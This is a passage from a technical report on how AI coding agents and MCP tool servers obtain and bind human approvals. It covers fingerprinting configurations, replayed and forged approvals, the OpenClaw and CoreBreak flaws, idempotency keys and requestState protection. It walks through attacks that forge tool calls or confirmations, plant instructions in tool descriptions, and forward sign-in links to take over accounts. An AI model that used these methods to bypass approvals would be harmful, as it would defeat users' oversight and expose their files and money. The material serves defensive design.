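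Mindgard and Breen argue that consent covers only what the user could see. When Alice trusted the folder in January, she saw the January version. Her answer still applies to changes made by a thief who steals a colleague's password in March or a contractor who joins in July, though she never had a chance to consider either of them. The prompt doesn't mention future changes. According to the security company Adversa AI, Claude Code's prompt once warned about a project's tool servers and let users opt out, but later versions ask only whether the user created or trusts the project.

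Anthropic and Mindgard both cite Microsoft's editor VS Code, and each is partly right. Anthropic notes that VS Code doesn't ask users again whether they trust a folder when its contents change. Mindgard quotes a separate rule from VS Code's documentation that requires users to confirm a tool server again after its configuration changes. VS Code therefore supports both lasting trust in the folder and renewed consent for the programs that an agent starts from it.

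The vendors' argument is fairly strong for a change that the team has reviewed and merged. It is much weaker in Breen's case, because Alice opened the branch to review it, so the review that was supposed to protect her hadn't happened yet. The comparison with build scripts doesn't help much here, since a careful reviewer can read a branch without building it. The attacker didn't need permission to change the project, because anyone can propose a change to a typical open source project.

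Approval fatigue is a real problem, but its severity depends on how often the new question appears. Mindgard expects most users not to see it in an ordinary week, because teams rarely change their tool servers. It gives no measurements, though, and a project still being set up might change them often. OpenAI's concern that several developer tools could ask about the same change is also reasonable. Even so, a rare question about a new program seems more useful than most questions coding agents already ask.

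### Storing a fingerprint

Belt, Breen and Mindgard all propose storing a fingerprint, or hash, of the approved configuration. For a tool server, the software could use the standard hash function SHA-256 to compute

F = SHA-256(command, arguments, environment variables, web address, type).

It stores F with the approval. Before it starts the server again, it computes F from the current configuration and reuses the approval only if the two values match.

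Suppose Alice's website project has a tool server called "site-tools", which starts with the command `node tools/server.js`. This is how the check could work:

1. On Monday, Alice reads the command and approves it. The software stores the name "site-tools" and a fingerprint that begins with 9c41.
2. On Thursday, a commit changes the command to `node tools/sync.js`.
3. When Alice next opens the agent, the software computes a new fingerprint, which begins with 5e07.
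4. The values differ, so the software doesn't start the server. It shows her the old and new commands and asks again.
5. If she agrees, it stores the new fingerprint. If she refuses, the server stays off.

Mindgard also wants the prompt to show who committed the change. This would help with honest mistakes, but Git lets people enter any author name, so an attacker could use a colleague's unless the project requires signed commits.

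How much a fingerprint catches depends on what goes into it:

| What changes after Alice's approval | Name only | Configuration | Configuration and the local files it names |
|---|---|---|---|
| The command starts a different script | Runs | Asks again | Asks again |
| The server gets a new environment variable | Runs | Asks again | Asks again |
| Someone rewrites `tools/server.js` | Runs | Runs | Asks again |
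| `tools/server.js` downloads a newer package | Runs | Runs | Runs |

Mindgard recommends the last column, which includes scripts that the configuration refers to. The problem in the final row is harder to fix. Many projects start a tool server with a command that downloads a package by name, and Belt notes that an attacker could publish a malicious version of that package without changing the project. Naming an exact version helps, and a fingerprint of the downloaded package would be better.

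Claude Code lets a project's configuration refer to an environment variable instead of containing its value, so each developer can use their own key or file location. But a fingerprint of the written text wouldn't change if the variable later pointed to a different program. Fingerprinting the filled-in values would detect that change, but Alice would then be asked for approval again every time she replaced an expired key.

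If the software keeps only the latest fingerprint, a developer who moves between two branches with different tool servers has to approve the configuration again after every switch. Keeping a list of every approved fingerprint avoids this, but an attacker could then restore an old configuration with a known weakness, and the software would accept it. Letting Alice remove old entries, or having them expire, would reduce that risk.

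Breen acknowledges that an attacker with access to the developer's computer could also change the stored fingerprints. This problem is limited, because such an attacker can usually do worse things directly. Breen also acknowledges that some people will approve the new prompt without reading it, which is the same approval fatigue that led products to remember approvals.

### A remote server that changes

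A remote tool server runs on someone else's computer, and the project's configuration contains little more than the server's web address. Totten (2026), in *A Remote MCP Server Can Rug Pull You*, points out that the operator can rewrite the server's tools at any time without changing the address. The fingerprint from the previous example would still match after such a change.

When a connected server announces that its tools have changed, Claude Code fetches the new list without requiring the user to reconnect. The model reads the tools' descriptions, so a malicious server operator can put an instruction in one and influence the agent before it calls any tool.

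A second fingerprint can cover the tool list, including each tool's name, description and expected arguments. If the operator adds "also send a copy to this address" to a description, the fingerprint changes and the software can ask for approval again. Totten calls this the right direction, but says his company Zuplo's gateway didn't yet do it automatically in June 2026. The gateway could limit which tools an agent saw, keep credentials away from the remote server and log each call.

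Suppose Alice approves a remote tool that converts invoices to PDF. A month later, the operator changes the program so that it also keeps a copy of every invoice. The address, name, description and arguments stay the same, and Alice still gets the PDF she expects. Both fingerprints match because neither includes the program itself, which she can't inspect.

Totten's other measures help only in part. Keeping Alice's mail token at the gateway would prevent the operator from stealing it, and the log would record which invoices the agent had sent, but not what happened to them afterwards. The calls would look the same before and after the change. Asking Alice to approve each invoice wouldn't reveal the change either, though it would let her hold back the sensitive ones. She could also run the converter on her own computer, where she can pin its version and fingerprint the program.

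## Replayed, stale and forged approvals

People expect a remembered approval to apply again, but when Alice taps "allow once", she expects one action, soon, on the machine named in the request. Software can still apply her answer somewhere else or at another time, or act on an answer she never gave.

### Five cases

| Case | Example on Alice's gateway | What the gateway has to check |
|---|---|---|
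| Replay in another context | Alice approves deleting "build-old" on her workstation. The approval releases the same command on her web server | The machine, the session and the requester |
| Second use in the same context | The command runs at 14:21. The next day a new build creates the folder again, and the old approval deletes it | How many times the approval has already worked |
| Answer after expiry | The question expires at 14:30. Alice's phone has no signal, and her tap arrives at 15:10 | The time |
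| Answer to a question that has since changed | While Alice is reading, the agent changes the folder in the waiting request to "build". Her tap releases the new version | That her answer refers to the version she saw |
| Answer nobody gave | Bob's program sends the gateway a message marked "approved by Alice" | Proof of who answered |

An approval is stale if it has expired, or if the request or the circumstances have changed since Alice gave it. A forged approval is one that Alice never gave.

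None of these checks replaces the others. A single-use limit doesn't protect the web server if the approval hasn't been used yet. A signature can show that Alice's phone produced an answer, but a copy of the answer has the same signature, so the gateway still has to count uses.

Kodathala and colleagues could measure the binding of approvals in eight systems for running agents, and they found gaps of this kind in four. In those four, something could change what ran after the approval, such as the program that resumes a paused run or the stored conversation. Their own gateway binds approvals and accepts each one only once. It stopped every replay and substitution in 27,108 trials, while approvals without binding allowed them every time. The researchers scripted the attacks, so the trials mostly confirm that the design works as intended.

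### An OpenClaw approval that worked on another machine

An OpenClaw gateway can run commands on several paired devices, which it calls nodes. OSV's entry for GHSA-6x2m-hqfw-hvpj describes a flaw in which an approval for one node also worked on another. If Alice's workstation and web server are both nodes, it could happen like this:

1. The agent asks to delete "build-old" on the workstation, and Alice allows it once.
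2. The gateway stores her approval under an ID.
3. A caller presents that ID but names the web server as the machine.
4. The gateway finds a valid approval. Nothing in it identifies the workstation, so the gateway sends the command to the web server.

On the server, "build-old" might be the copy of the website Alice keeps in case the new one fails. The flaw only allowed replays among machines on the same gateway, but a mistake can do much more damage on some of those machines than on others.

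Version 2026.2.23 fixed it. OpenClaw now requires a node's ID in each such request, stores it with the approval, and blocks the command on any other node.

### Changed environment variables

OpenClaw had to repair the same approvals again in a release with a version number dated three days later. OSV's *OpenClaw Node system.run approval context-binding weakness in approval-enabled host=node flows* (2026) covers CVE-2026-32058, in which a caller could reuse an approved request with different environment variables. Environment variables are named settings that a program receives when it starts, and some change what it does. For example, Git can read the name of a comparison program from GIT_EXTERNAL_DIFF. If Alice approved `git diff`, which normally just shows changes to files, an attacker could change that variable to make Git start a program of their choice.

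The attacker needed an approval ID from the same context, and the gateway had to run commands on nodes and rely on approvals to keep those commands unchanged. OpenClaw considers this uncommon, and the flaw's severity is 2.6 out of 10.

The repair, in version 2026.2.26, ties each approval to:

- the command and its arguments
- the working folder
- the agent and the session
- a hash of the environment variables

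If any of these is missing or differs, OpenClaw refuses the command. It also removed an older, looser comparison it had used for approvals without these details, and separately blocked GIT_EXTERNAL_DIFF.

Together with the node ID, this binding stops replays on another machine or in another session. It also catches a changed question if the change affects the command, the folder or the variables. Wang's own token similarly stopped every use in a different session, although he constructed the mismatch instead of recording two real sessions.

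The binding leaves the other three cases open. If someone presents the approval again in the same session, every field still matches. The fields include no time, so the binding can't detect a late answer. They also don't identify the approver, so a forged answer with the right action details would match too. OpenClaw has to handle these cases elsewhere, and its deadline for answers and lists of approvers partly do so. The advisory doesn't mention a limit on how many times an approval can be used.

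The hash also protected only the variables included in it. OSV reports that OpenClaw before version 2026.4.2 processed variable names differently for approval and execution. According to Corgea, some names that Windows accepts could be missing from the approval but still reach the command. A single canonical form of the action would prevent this mistake.

### CoreBreak

At the Black Hat USA security conference in August 2026, Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi presented a group of flaws they call CoreBreak. In the affected products, an attacker could supply data in the format of a model's tool call, and the software ran the tool without checking where the call came from. According to The Hacker News (2026), the model never ran in several of the attacks, so safety instructions in its prompt had no effect.

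The attacks had different preconditions:

| Product | What the attacker needed | What the software accepted | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents | A login that could send requests to the agent | A tool call in the last message of the request | Amazon's servers have rejected such calls since July 31, 2026 |
| Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), tool confirmations | A way to add or change events in the session history | A forged confirmation | ADK 2.5.0 compares the confirmation with the original call |
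| Google's ADK, resumable mode, which is off by default | A way to send a user message that contained a function call | The user's function call, as if the model had written it | ADK 2.5.0 rejects function calls in user messages |
| Vercel's harness packages for the coding agents Codex and OpenCode | Code already running in the agent's Linux sandbox, and at least one tool outside it | A request from any process with an approved script's path in its command line | Versions 1.0.29 (Codex) and 1.0.28 (OpenCode) require a one-time authorization |

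AWS's bulletin *CVE-2026-18830* (2026) adds that an attacker could use only the tools the operator had configured for that agent. AWS made the change on its servers, so customers didn't need to install anything. The advisories don't address whether anyone exploited these flaws before the fixes.

The confirmation flaw in Google's ADK is the clearest example of a forged approval. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-18236 Detail* (2026), ADK didn't verify that the tool belonged to the agent, that the tool needed confirmation, or that the confirmed arguments matched the original call. Without the last check, a confirmation could be for a $5,000 refund when the agent had proposed one for only $5.

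The three new checks prevent a confirmation from releasing a call the agent never made, but none of them verifies who confirmed. So someone who can still write to the session history might be able to answer "yes" to a genuine confirmation request, unless the application protects the history or authenticates the answer separately.

In the other CoreBreak attacks, the attacker forged the tool call instead of the approval. Vercel's fix, described in NVD's *CVE-2026-64650 Detail*, detects tool calls in the model's output and creates a short-lived authorization for each one. A request from the sandbox must match the tool name and input exactly, and each authorization works only once. The fix doesn't help if a planted instruction causes the model to write the call, because the call then really comes from the model.

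### The disputed path in Strands

AWS fixed AgentCore but left similar behavior in Strands, the open-source toolkit that the researchers say AgentCore's harness is built on. In the Python version, if the last message in the history contains a tool call, the agent runs the tool without querying the model. The Hacker News found this code still present on August 5. An April proposal to remove it had ended in June without being merged.

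AWS told the researchers that this is the customer's responsibility. According to Strands Agents' *Trusted Message History*, the agent treats its history as trusted input, and developers should build it only from their own application's data. If they must accept a history that a user can influence, they should remove tool calls from the end until the last message has none. Removing one message isn't always enough, because the message before it may contain another call. Forged tool results earlier in the history can still mislead the model.

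AWS reasonably points out that a library can't tell who wrote a message. An application isn't exposed if only it can write to its history. But in the managed service, AWS receives the request and can reject a caller's tool call before it enters the history.

But a developer could easily pass a user's messages to Strands without realizing that one of them can start a tool. Wysopal points out in *Who Authorized That Tool Call?* that software scanners won't warn about this either, because they look for versions with known flaws and Strands has no fixed version to compare against. The shortcut would be safer if it were off by default. The Hacker News also describes a narrower branch in the same code that restores a tool call the agent itself stored before an interruption, so resuming an interrupted agent doesn't seem to require trusting whatever message comes last.

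### Approvals that pass through the client

Some applications have no trusted history on the server. The *Tool Approvals* documentation for AI SDK, Vercel's toolkit for building AI applications, describes a common arrangement in which the server keeps no copy of the conversation and the client sends all of it with each turn. The approval request and its answer therefore both come back from the client.

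Vercel's release note *ai@6.0.202* describes a bug that let a client invent a message with an already approved tool call and choose its arguments, and the server would run it. The server now checks the arguments against the tool's required format and applies its approval policy again, so an approval can't override a policy that forbids the call. But if the policy only requires a person's approval, a client can still forge one that passes these checks.

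To prevent this, developers can give the server an optional secret key. The server uses it to compute a signature over the tool's name, the call's ID and the arguments, and sends the signature with the approval request. When the answer comes back, the server recomputes the signature and refuses the call if the two differ. A genuine approval also fails if the operator replaces the key before the answer arrives, and the user has to approve again.

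The signature shows that the server sent the request, but not who answered it. If Bob's client received a signed request about Alice's mail, it could return the request with "approved" attached. The signed fields also don't include a deadline or a limit on uses. A gateway shared by Alice and Bob would need to check separately who answered and whether the approval has expired or been used up.

At first, two different calls could have the same signature. Vercel's *ai@7.0.36* explains that the server joined the signed fields with line breaks, although a field could itself contain one. A tool called "a" with the ID "b, line break, c" produced the same text as a tool called "a, line break, b" with the ID "c". Vercel now uses a format that keeps the fields distinct. (MCP has its own rules on expiry and binding for the state it passes through clients.)

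### The gap between check and use

Even a genuine, timely approval of the right command can be out of date by the time the command runs. Single approvals have the same time-of-check to time-of-use problem as trusted projects. Alice may take twenty minutes to answer, and the gateway may then wait for another job to finish before running the command.

| What changes after the question | Example | What the gateway should do |
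|---|---|---|
| The object | A colleague saves new files in "build-old" | Ask again and show the new files |
| The program behind a name | The system now finds a different program called `cat` | Refuse, because the approved program isn't the one that would run |
| A person's rights | Alice removes Bob from the project while his request is waiting | Stop and check whether the request is still allowed |
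| The terms | A $200 flight now costs $340 | Ask again, unless Alice approved a higher limit |
| Something unrelated | Another project's log file gets longer | Run the command |

Wang tested the second example by setting up a computer on which the permitted name `cat`, normally a program that displays files, pointed to another program that wrote to a settings file. Vuppala's design in Biometric Update covers a change in rights. If Emily has moved to another customer's account since she asked for the dashboard, the system pauses her request for review even though the approver has agreed.

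A reasonable rule is to ask again when the change could have altered the person's answer. The gateway can't judge this in general, so the approval record has to list the facts that matter. Listing too few lets harmful changes through, but listing too many adds to approval fatigue by producing more questions. If Alice wants to archive everything in her inbox, an approval tied to the inbox's exact contents may fail each time a new message arrives. It would be better to tie the approval to the 212 messages she saw and leave later ones in the inbox.

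A short deadline helps because less can change in five minutes than in a day. But it doesn't detect changes, so it won't catch a colleague saving a file one second after Alice answers.

Checking again just before the command runs makes the gap smaller, but closing it requires the check and the action to happen together. Some services accept a change only if the object still has the version number the caller expects. For a local folder, the gateway could move "build-old" somewhere other programs can't write, then compare its contents with what Alice saw, and delete it only if they match.

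*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, found only two papers on how often this gap affects agents. One studied ten open-source browser agents, which can plan a click and then act on a page that has changed. The other, *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025), tested agents on 66 tasks. Together, rewriting prompts, monitoring whether data had changed, and combining checking and acting into one tool reduced the rate of such flaws from 12% to 8%. Both papers concern checks made by the agent. Waiting for a person usually takes longer, which gives more time for something to change.

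### Honest retries

Limiting an approval to one use can cause trouble when a network fails. Suppose Alice approves a $500 payment to a supplier, but the bank's reply gets lost. The gateway can't determine whether the payment went through. If it doesn't retry, the supplier may never get paid, but if it does, Alice may pay twice.

*Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) explains why single-use tokens don't solve this. The agent sees a timeout and asks to make the payment again. A gateway that only records used tokens issues a new one, and the second payment goes through. Each token was used only once, but Alice's single approval led to $1,000 in payments. Xu and colleagues call this "semantic replay", and it can happen without an attacker. They ran three families of models through 10,152 simulated tasks with unclear outcomes, such as a missing reply, and report that the agents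 frequently repeated an equivalent call.

The solution is an idempotency key, a string that identifies one intended action and stays the same on every attempt:

1. Alice approves the payment. The gateway stores one record for this approval and creates the key "pay-81c2".
2. The gateway marks the record as in progress and sends the payment to the bank with the key.
3. The bank makes the payment and stores the key with the receipt. The reply gets lost.
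4. The agent asks again. The gateway finds the existing record and sends the same payment with the same key.
5. The bank recognizes the key and returns the first receipt without paying again.
6. The gateway marks the record as complete.

The gateway has to create the key because a model that starts over might create a different one. It also has to change the record to "in progress" in a single step so that two copies of the agent can't both start the payment. *Beyond Approved Actions* places a similar step after its checks for expiry and changed circumstances, so a stale approval fails before anything happens.

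In the system Xu and colleagues built, an authorization consists of three things: the exact action, the particular confirmation, and the number of permitted uses, b. If the software works correctly, then

actions carried out ≤ attempts admitted ≤ uses issued ≤ b.

A retry with the same key doesn't count as another admitted attempt. For Alice's payment, b is 1. Including the confirmation lets the gateway distinguish a retry from a second payment that she really wants:

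| What arrives after the first payment | Response |
|---|---|
| The same request again, from the same caller | Return the first receipt |
| The same approval with a new token | Return the first receipt |
| The same approval with another amount or payee | Refuse, and ask Alice about the new payment |
| The same request from a caller with no right to it | Refuse, without showing the receipt |
| A new approval from Alice for another $500 | Create a new key and pay again |

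An attacker's copy of the request may look identical to a legitimate retry, but the key lets the gateway prevent a second payment without telling them apart. The gateway still has to check the caller, because the receipt may contain private information.

Xu and colleagues got the same protection from an ordinary server-side database as from their own signed format. The protection comes from keeping a lasting record of the approval, so a gateway that stores its records only in memory could lose that protection if it crashes.

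The bank also has to honor the key. If it doesn't, the gateway can limit how many times it starts a payment, but it can't retry safely after a lost reply. The same problem arises with a mail service that doesn't support such keys. The gateway could check Alice's "Sent" folder before trying again. If the folder doesn't show whether the message was sent, the gateway should tell her that it may have been and let her decide whether to send it again.

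## How the Model Context Protocol resumes a call that waited for an answer

Since its revision of 28 July 2026, MCP has sent the record of a paused action through the client, as AI SDK does. When a server needs an answer from Alice partway through a call, it ends the call and returns the question with an opaque value called requestState. Her client then repeats the call with her answer and the same requestState. The server doesn't have to store anything between the two calls, but it has to read from the client's message which action was waiting and how far it had got.

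### Why the server no longer waits

Under the older revisions, a server asked its question over an open connection and kept the call running until the answer came. Roth and McCaffrey (2026), in *Multi Round-Trip Requests*, the proposal behind the change, explain why this worked badly for services that run as several copies behind a load balancer, which distributes requests among them:

1. Alice's client calls a tool, and the load balancer sends the call to copy A.
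2. Copy A sends a question over the open connection.
3. The client sends her answer as a separate request, which the load balancer sends to copy B.
4. Copy A somehow has to find the answer that copy B received.
5. Copy A finishes the call over the connection from step 2.

Step 4 needs either a database that all copies share or a load balancer that always sends Alice's messages to the same copy. The database is expensive for a simple tool and can fail. With the load balancer, Alice loses the call if copy A crashes. In both cases, copy A has to keep the call in memory, although Alice might answer days later or never.

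In the new pattern, any copy of the server can handle the repeated call, because the call contains everything the server needs. Servers may pause only three kinds of request this way: tool calls, requests for a prompt, and requests to read a resource such as a file. According to the Model Context Protocol's Python documentation, a tool that still uses the old pattern to request an answer fails on a connection that uses the new revision.

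### The messages for "Delete 3 files?"

Körbächer (2026), in *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests*, uses a tool that asks "Delete 3 files?" as his example. Suppose Alice's client calls such a tool, `clean_logs`, for the folder "website". The server finds three log files and returns this reply, shortened here:

```json
{
  "id": 1,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "input_required",
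    "requestState": "v1.k3Xw9...",
    "inputRequests": {
      "confirm": {
        "method": "elicitation/create",
        "params": { "message": "Delete 3 files?", "mode": "form" }
      }
    }
  }
}
```

That reply ends the first call. "Elicitation" is MCP's word for a question to the user. The client shows Alice a form with a checkbox, she ticks it and submits, and the client calls the tool again:

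```json
{
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "clean_logs",
    "arguments": { "folder": "website" },
    "requestState": "v1.k3Xw9...",
    "inputResponses": {
      "confirm": { "action": "accept", "content": { "confirmed": true } }
    }
  }
}
```

The second call has a new ID because the protocol treats it as an independent request. The name "confirm" links the answer to its question. The client must return requestState exactly as it received it and must not try to read it.

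The action "accept" means only that Alice submitted the form. If she had left the box empty, the action would still be "accept", but "confirmed" would be false, so the server has to read both. The other actions are "decline", when she refuses, and "cancel", when she closes the form without choosing. The Model Context Protocol's TypeScript guide, *input_required*, warns that one of its helper functions returns the same empty result for a refusal and a missing answer. A tool that relies on this function may ask Alice the same question again after she has refused.

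### Skipping the question or swapping the files

The server needs requestState here because the arguments name only the folder. The state holds the names of the three files and the step the tool has reached. Suppose the developer encodes it in base64, which writes data as plain letters and digits and which anyone can reverse. A dishonest client could then edit it:

| Field in the state | What the server sent | What the client returns |
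|---|---|---|
| Step | 1, waiting for confirmation | 2, confirmed |
| Files | access.log, app.log, error.log | customers.db |

The server continues from step 2 and deletes the customer database, and nobody sees a question. This makes the server a confused deputy, because the client chose the file and the server used its own permission to delete it. Comparing the arguments of the two calls wouldn't reveal the change, since both name the folder "website".

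Protecting the state prevents these edits but, like AI SDK's signature, it doesn't prove who answered. Alice's answer is sent separately from the state, in a part of the message that the client writes. Even an honest client may answer without asking a person. The sample client in *Multi-round-trip requests*, Model Context Protocol's guide to the official Python SDK (a library for building MCP clients and servers), answers the server's question in code. The server can check that a "yes" applies to the three log files, but the client still has to check that it came from Alice.

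The server can also undermine its own check by writing "confirmed" into the state when it asks the question, because anyone who returns that state then passes, even after a refusal. The TypeScript guide therefore tells developers to record in the state only what earlier answers have proved.

### What servers must do and what they should do

MCP's specification uses MUST for requirements and SHOULD for recommendations that a developer needs a good reason to ignore. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* has rules of both kinds:

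| Rule for the server | Strength |
|---|---|
| Treat a returned requestState as something an attacker may have written | MUST |
| Protect the state against changes, and refuse it if the check fails | MUST, if the state affects authorization, access to resources or business logic |
| Include the authenticated principal, and refuse the state from anyone else | SHOULD |
| Include a short expiry, and refuse the state afterwards | SHOULD |
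| Include the original method and a digest (a hash) of its important parameters, and refuse the state on any other request | SHOULD |
| Enforce single use on the server | MUST, if a state may take effect only once |

A server can meet the second rule with an HMAC (a signature computed with a secret key) or with authenticated encryption, which also hides the contents. It may skip this protection only if the worst result of tampering is a failed request. The recommended details have to go inside the protected part, or a client could change the expiry.

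Roth and McCaffrey's proposal required the server to bind the state cryptographically to a user if it contained anything specific to that user. The published page only recommends including the principal. But *Elicitation*, another page of the Model Context Protocol specification, requires servers to bind elicitation requests to the client and the user's identity. A server that asks Alice for confirmation therefore seems to need this binding, although a developer who read only the page on requestState would think it was optional.

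### Ten minutes with the Python SDK

The Python SDK follows all three recommendations by default. Before the state leaves the server, the SDK adds an expiry time (600 seconds away by default), the method, the tool's name, a digest of the arguments and, if the user has logged in, the principal, then encrypts everything. When the state comes back, the SDK decrypts it and compares each item with the new request.

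Suppose the server asks "Delete 3 files?" at 14:00, so the state expires at 14:10. Here are five separate ways the story could continue:

| What arrives | When | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's "yes" | 14:09 | Every check passes, and the server deletes the files |
| Alice's "yes", after a delay | 14:11 | Refused, because the state has expired |
| A copy of the state that Bob found in a log, sent with his own login | 14:04 | Refused, because the principal differs |
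| Alice's "yes" on a call that names the folder "shop" | 14:04 | Refused, because the digest of the arguments differs |
| A second copy of a "yes" that already worked at 14:02 | 14:05 | Every check passes, and the server deletes the files again |

In the last case, the website might have started a new app.log at 14:03, which the second deletion would remove. The copy could come from a client that lost the first reply and retried, or from someone who has obtained Alice's login. It has the right user, tool and arguments and arrives in time. The specification warns that these bindings don't guarantee single use. The checking code in the Model Context Protocol's *request_state* compares the items above but keeps no list of states it has already accepted.

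Körbächer recommends a record on the server for operations that destroy something or may happen only once. It can work like the idempotency key for Alice's payment, except that the identifier travels inside the state:

1. At 14:00, the server creates a random identifier, "del-4f2a", and puts it in the protected state with the file names.
2. Alice's answer arrives at 14:02 and passes the checks. The server writes "del-4f2a, in progress" to a database that all its copies share and that accepts each identifier only once.
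3. The server deletes the files and adds the result to the entry.
4. The second copy arrives at 14:05 and passes the same checks, but the database already contains "del-4f2a". The server returns the first result and deletes nothing.

If the server crashes between steps 2 and 3, the entry stays "in progress" and the server has to check which files still exist. It can remove the entry ten minutes after Alice's answer, because every copy of the old state has expired by then, as long as it issues no new state for a used identifier.

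This brings back some of the shared storage that the new pattern was supposed to avoid, but only for the tools that need it. A tool that looks up the weather doesn't, because it can safely run twice.

### Other choices in the Python SDK

When a developer declares a question through the SDK's own feature for asking users, the SDK ties the answer to the exact question as well as to the call. If the developer rewords the question while Alice is thinking, the SDK asks her again instead of applying her answer to the new wording. Developers who build the state by hand, as in the example with the log files, have to add a question identifier and check it themselves.

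This check detects a change only if it alters the question's wording. Suppose a tool writes its question by counting the current log files, and Alice is asked "Delete 3 files?" If a fourth file appears before she answers, the question becomes "Delete 4 files?" and the SDK sends it to her again. If another file replaces one of the three, the question stays the same and the SDK accepts her old answer. Listing the file names would solve this. The guide generally advises against putting changeable data in a question, because a message with the current time or a live exchange rate is different every time. The SDK then rejects every answer as out of date until the client reaches its limit, ten rounds by default. File names change rarely enough that this shouldn't be a problem, and when they do change, Alice should see the question again.

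A tool that asks several questions gets a fresh ten minutes for each. With five questions, Alice's first answer could be forty minutes old when the tool acts. A developer who wants a deadline for the whole exchange has to store the starting time in the state and check it. Asking for the confirmation last also helps.

Every failed check returns the same error, "Invalid or expired requestState", and only the server's log records the reason. An attacker who changes one thing at a time therefore can't tell which check failed. Honest users can't tell either, but the remedy is always to start the call again.

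According to the guide, the most common failure is a key mismatch, not an attack. By default, the SDK creates its key when the server starts and keeps it only in that process's memory. If the server restarts while Alice is reading, or the load balancer sends her answer to another copy, the process that receives it can't decrypt the state. Operators who run several copies have to give all of them the same secret, at least 32 bytes long. To replace it without interrupting anyone, they first configure every copy to accept the new key, then start using it, and remove the old one ten minutes later. When operators supply their own key, the SDK also puts the server's name in the state, so a different service that shares the secret will reject that state.

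The check on the principal has the most exceptions, because it depends on how people log in:

| How requests reach the server | What the SDK ties the state to | Can Bob use Alice's state? |
|---|---|---|
| With an access token that identifies the user and the client | The client, the token's issuer and the user | No, even if both use the same app |
| With a token check that doesn't report the user | The client only | Yes, if the client's ID is a web address that everyone with that app shares |
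| Through a proxy that handles the login itself | Nothing | Yes |
| Without a login | Nothing | Yes |
| Through Alice's gateway, which sends her token for everyone | Alice | Yes, because Bob's requests look like hers |

The other checks still work in these cases, so Bob would have to repeat Alice's call exactly, before the state expires. Developers can supply their own way of identifying the user through the `bind_principal` setting. That would fix the case in the third row if the proxy reliably passes the logged-in user's identity to the server. The SDK's lower-level server class, meant for developers who want more control, sends the state unprotected until they turn the protection on.

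### The TypeScript SDK

The official TypeScript SDK leaves protection to the developer. According to Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*, a tool receives the returned state exactly as the client sent it unless the developer has installed a function to verify it. The SDK offers a helper that creates and verifies signed states:

| | Python SDK, standard server | TypeScript SDK with the optional helper |
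|---|---|---|
| Active without any setup | Yes | No |
| Can the client read the state? | No, the SDK encrypts it | Yes, the helper only signs it |
| Default expiry | 600 seconds | 600 seconds |
| Tied to the user | Yes, if the server can identify one | Only if the developer adds it |
| Tied to the tool and arguments | Yes | Only if the developer adds it |

A developer who copies the official examples may still leave gaps. The helper in the TypeScript guide's example has a key and an expiry but doesn't bind the state to a user or a tool. If two tools on that server both used a state that says "confirmed", a confirmation for the first could work for the second. Model Context Protocol's *server/requestStateCodec*, from the SDK's beta documentation, gives an example that binds the state to the method and the client's ID. But the method is `tools/call` for every tool, and the client's ID may be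 the same for everyone who uses the same app. For the log files, a developer would need to add the user, the tool's name and a digest of the arguments to the binding.

The Python SDK's default seems better for tools that delete files or spend money, because a developer's mistake is much easier to notice. A developer who forgets to share the SDK's key gets error messages and has to fix the problem. With the TypeScript SDK, a server seems to work even if its developer forgot to add the protection. There is still a reasonable case for the TypeScript approach, since the specification allows servers to leave state unprotected when it contains nothing worth protecting, and the developer knows best which details matter.

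### Questions that send the user to a web page

The specification forbids servers from asking for passwords, API keys, access tokens or payment details through a form in the client, because the answers could end up in a log or in the text that the model reads. Instead, servers must use what MCP calls URL mode, in which the server sends a web address and the user enters the information on that page. The client must show the full address and get the user's consent before opening it, and must open the page in a way that prevents the client and the model from reading what the user types.

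Suppose Alice asks a tool to pay an invoice, and the server returns a link to a payment page. When she agrees to open it, her client repeats the call with the answer "accept". In URL mode, "accept" means only that she agreed to open the page. She may not have paid yet, or she may have closed the page without paying. If the server treated "accept" as proof of payment, it could mark an unpaid invoice as paid.

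The client can't tell whether the payment went through, because it doesn't see what happens on the page. Under the November 2025 revision, the server could notify the client when the user had finished (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The July revision removed that notification. When the client repeats the call, the server now has to check whether the payment went through, either from its own records or with the help of requestState. If it didn't, the server can ask again or hold the repeated call until Alice has finished.

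A server could also keep replying "not yet" without sending a new question, but the Python client's defaults make this impractical. The client waits at most a quarter of a second between such replies and stops after ten rounds, so Alice would have only about two seconds, plus network delays, to pay. The specification recommends that clients let users retry the call by hand, which works much better for a person entering card details.

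### The person who finishes must be the person who began

URL mode also creates a new way to take over someone's account, because a link can be passed on. Suppose Alice and Bob each have their own login on a server that can connect to a cloud storage service:

1. Bob calls a tool that needs a storage account.
2. The server sends his client a link that starts the storage service's OAuth sign-in.
3. Bob sends the link to Alice instead of opening it.
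4. Alice opens it. She knows and trusts the server, so she gives her consent.
5. The storage service sends the server an authorization code, and the server exchanges it for a token to Alice's files.
6. The server stores the token under Bob's name, because he made the request.
7. Bob calls the tool again and reads Alice's files.

Protecting requestState doesn't prevent this, because Bob returns his own genuine state, on his own call, before it expires. The specification instead requires the server to ensure that the person who completes the sign-in is the one who started the request.

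In the specification's example, the link leads to a page on the server's own website. Alice's browser has a cookie from her login there. The server compares the user identified by that cookie with the user whose client made the request, and sends the browser on to the storage service only if they match. Here the cookie identifies Alice but the request came from Bob's client, so the server stops. A server without a website needs another way to make this comparison.

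Bob can edit the link before he sends it, so the server can't trust a user name written in it. If the link ended in "user=bob" and the page compared only that name with the cookie, he could change it to "user=alice" and the check would pass. The server has to get the requester's identity from its own records or from a value it has signed.

The server also needs to check the browser when it returns from the storage service. Under the November 2025 revision, each such question had an identifier, `elicitationId`, which the documentation for MCP's C# and Go SDKs also used as the OAuth state value, according to Descope's *What the July 2026 MCP Revision Means for Identity*. The July revision removed the identifier, so servers now have to create their own state value, store it with the verified user and check it when the authorization code arrives. Without that check, Bob could pass the first page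 himself and send Alice the address he receives next, as in the attack on FastMCP's callback.

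## Passing the user's authority along with each action

The server in the last example can stop Bob because it has a record of whose client made the request. Alice's mail provider has no such record because the gateway sends it her token with every request. Several designs try to fix this by sending the missing information with each action, so the service can check whom the agent is acting for, which agent it is, and what limits apply.

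### A token that names Alice and the agent

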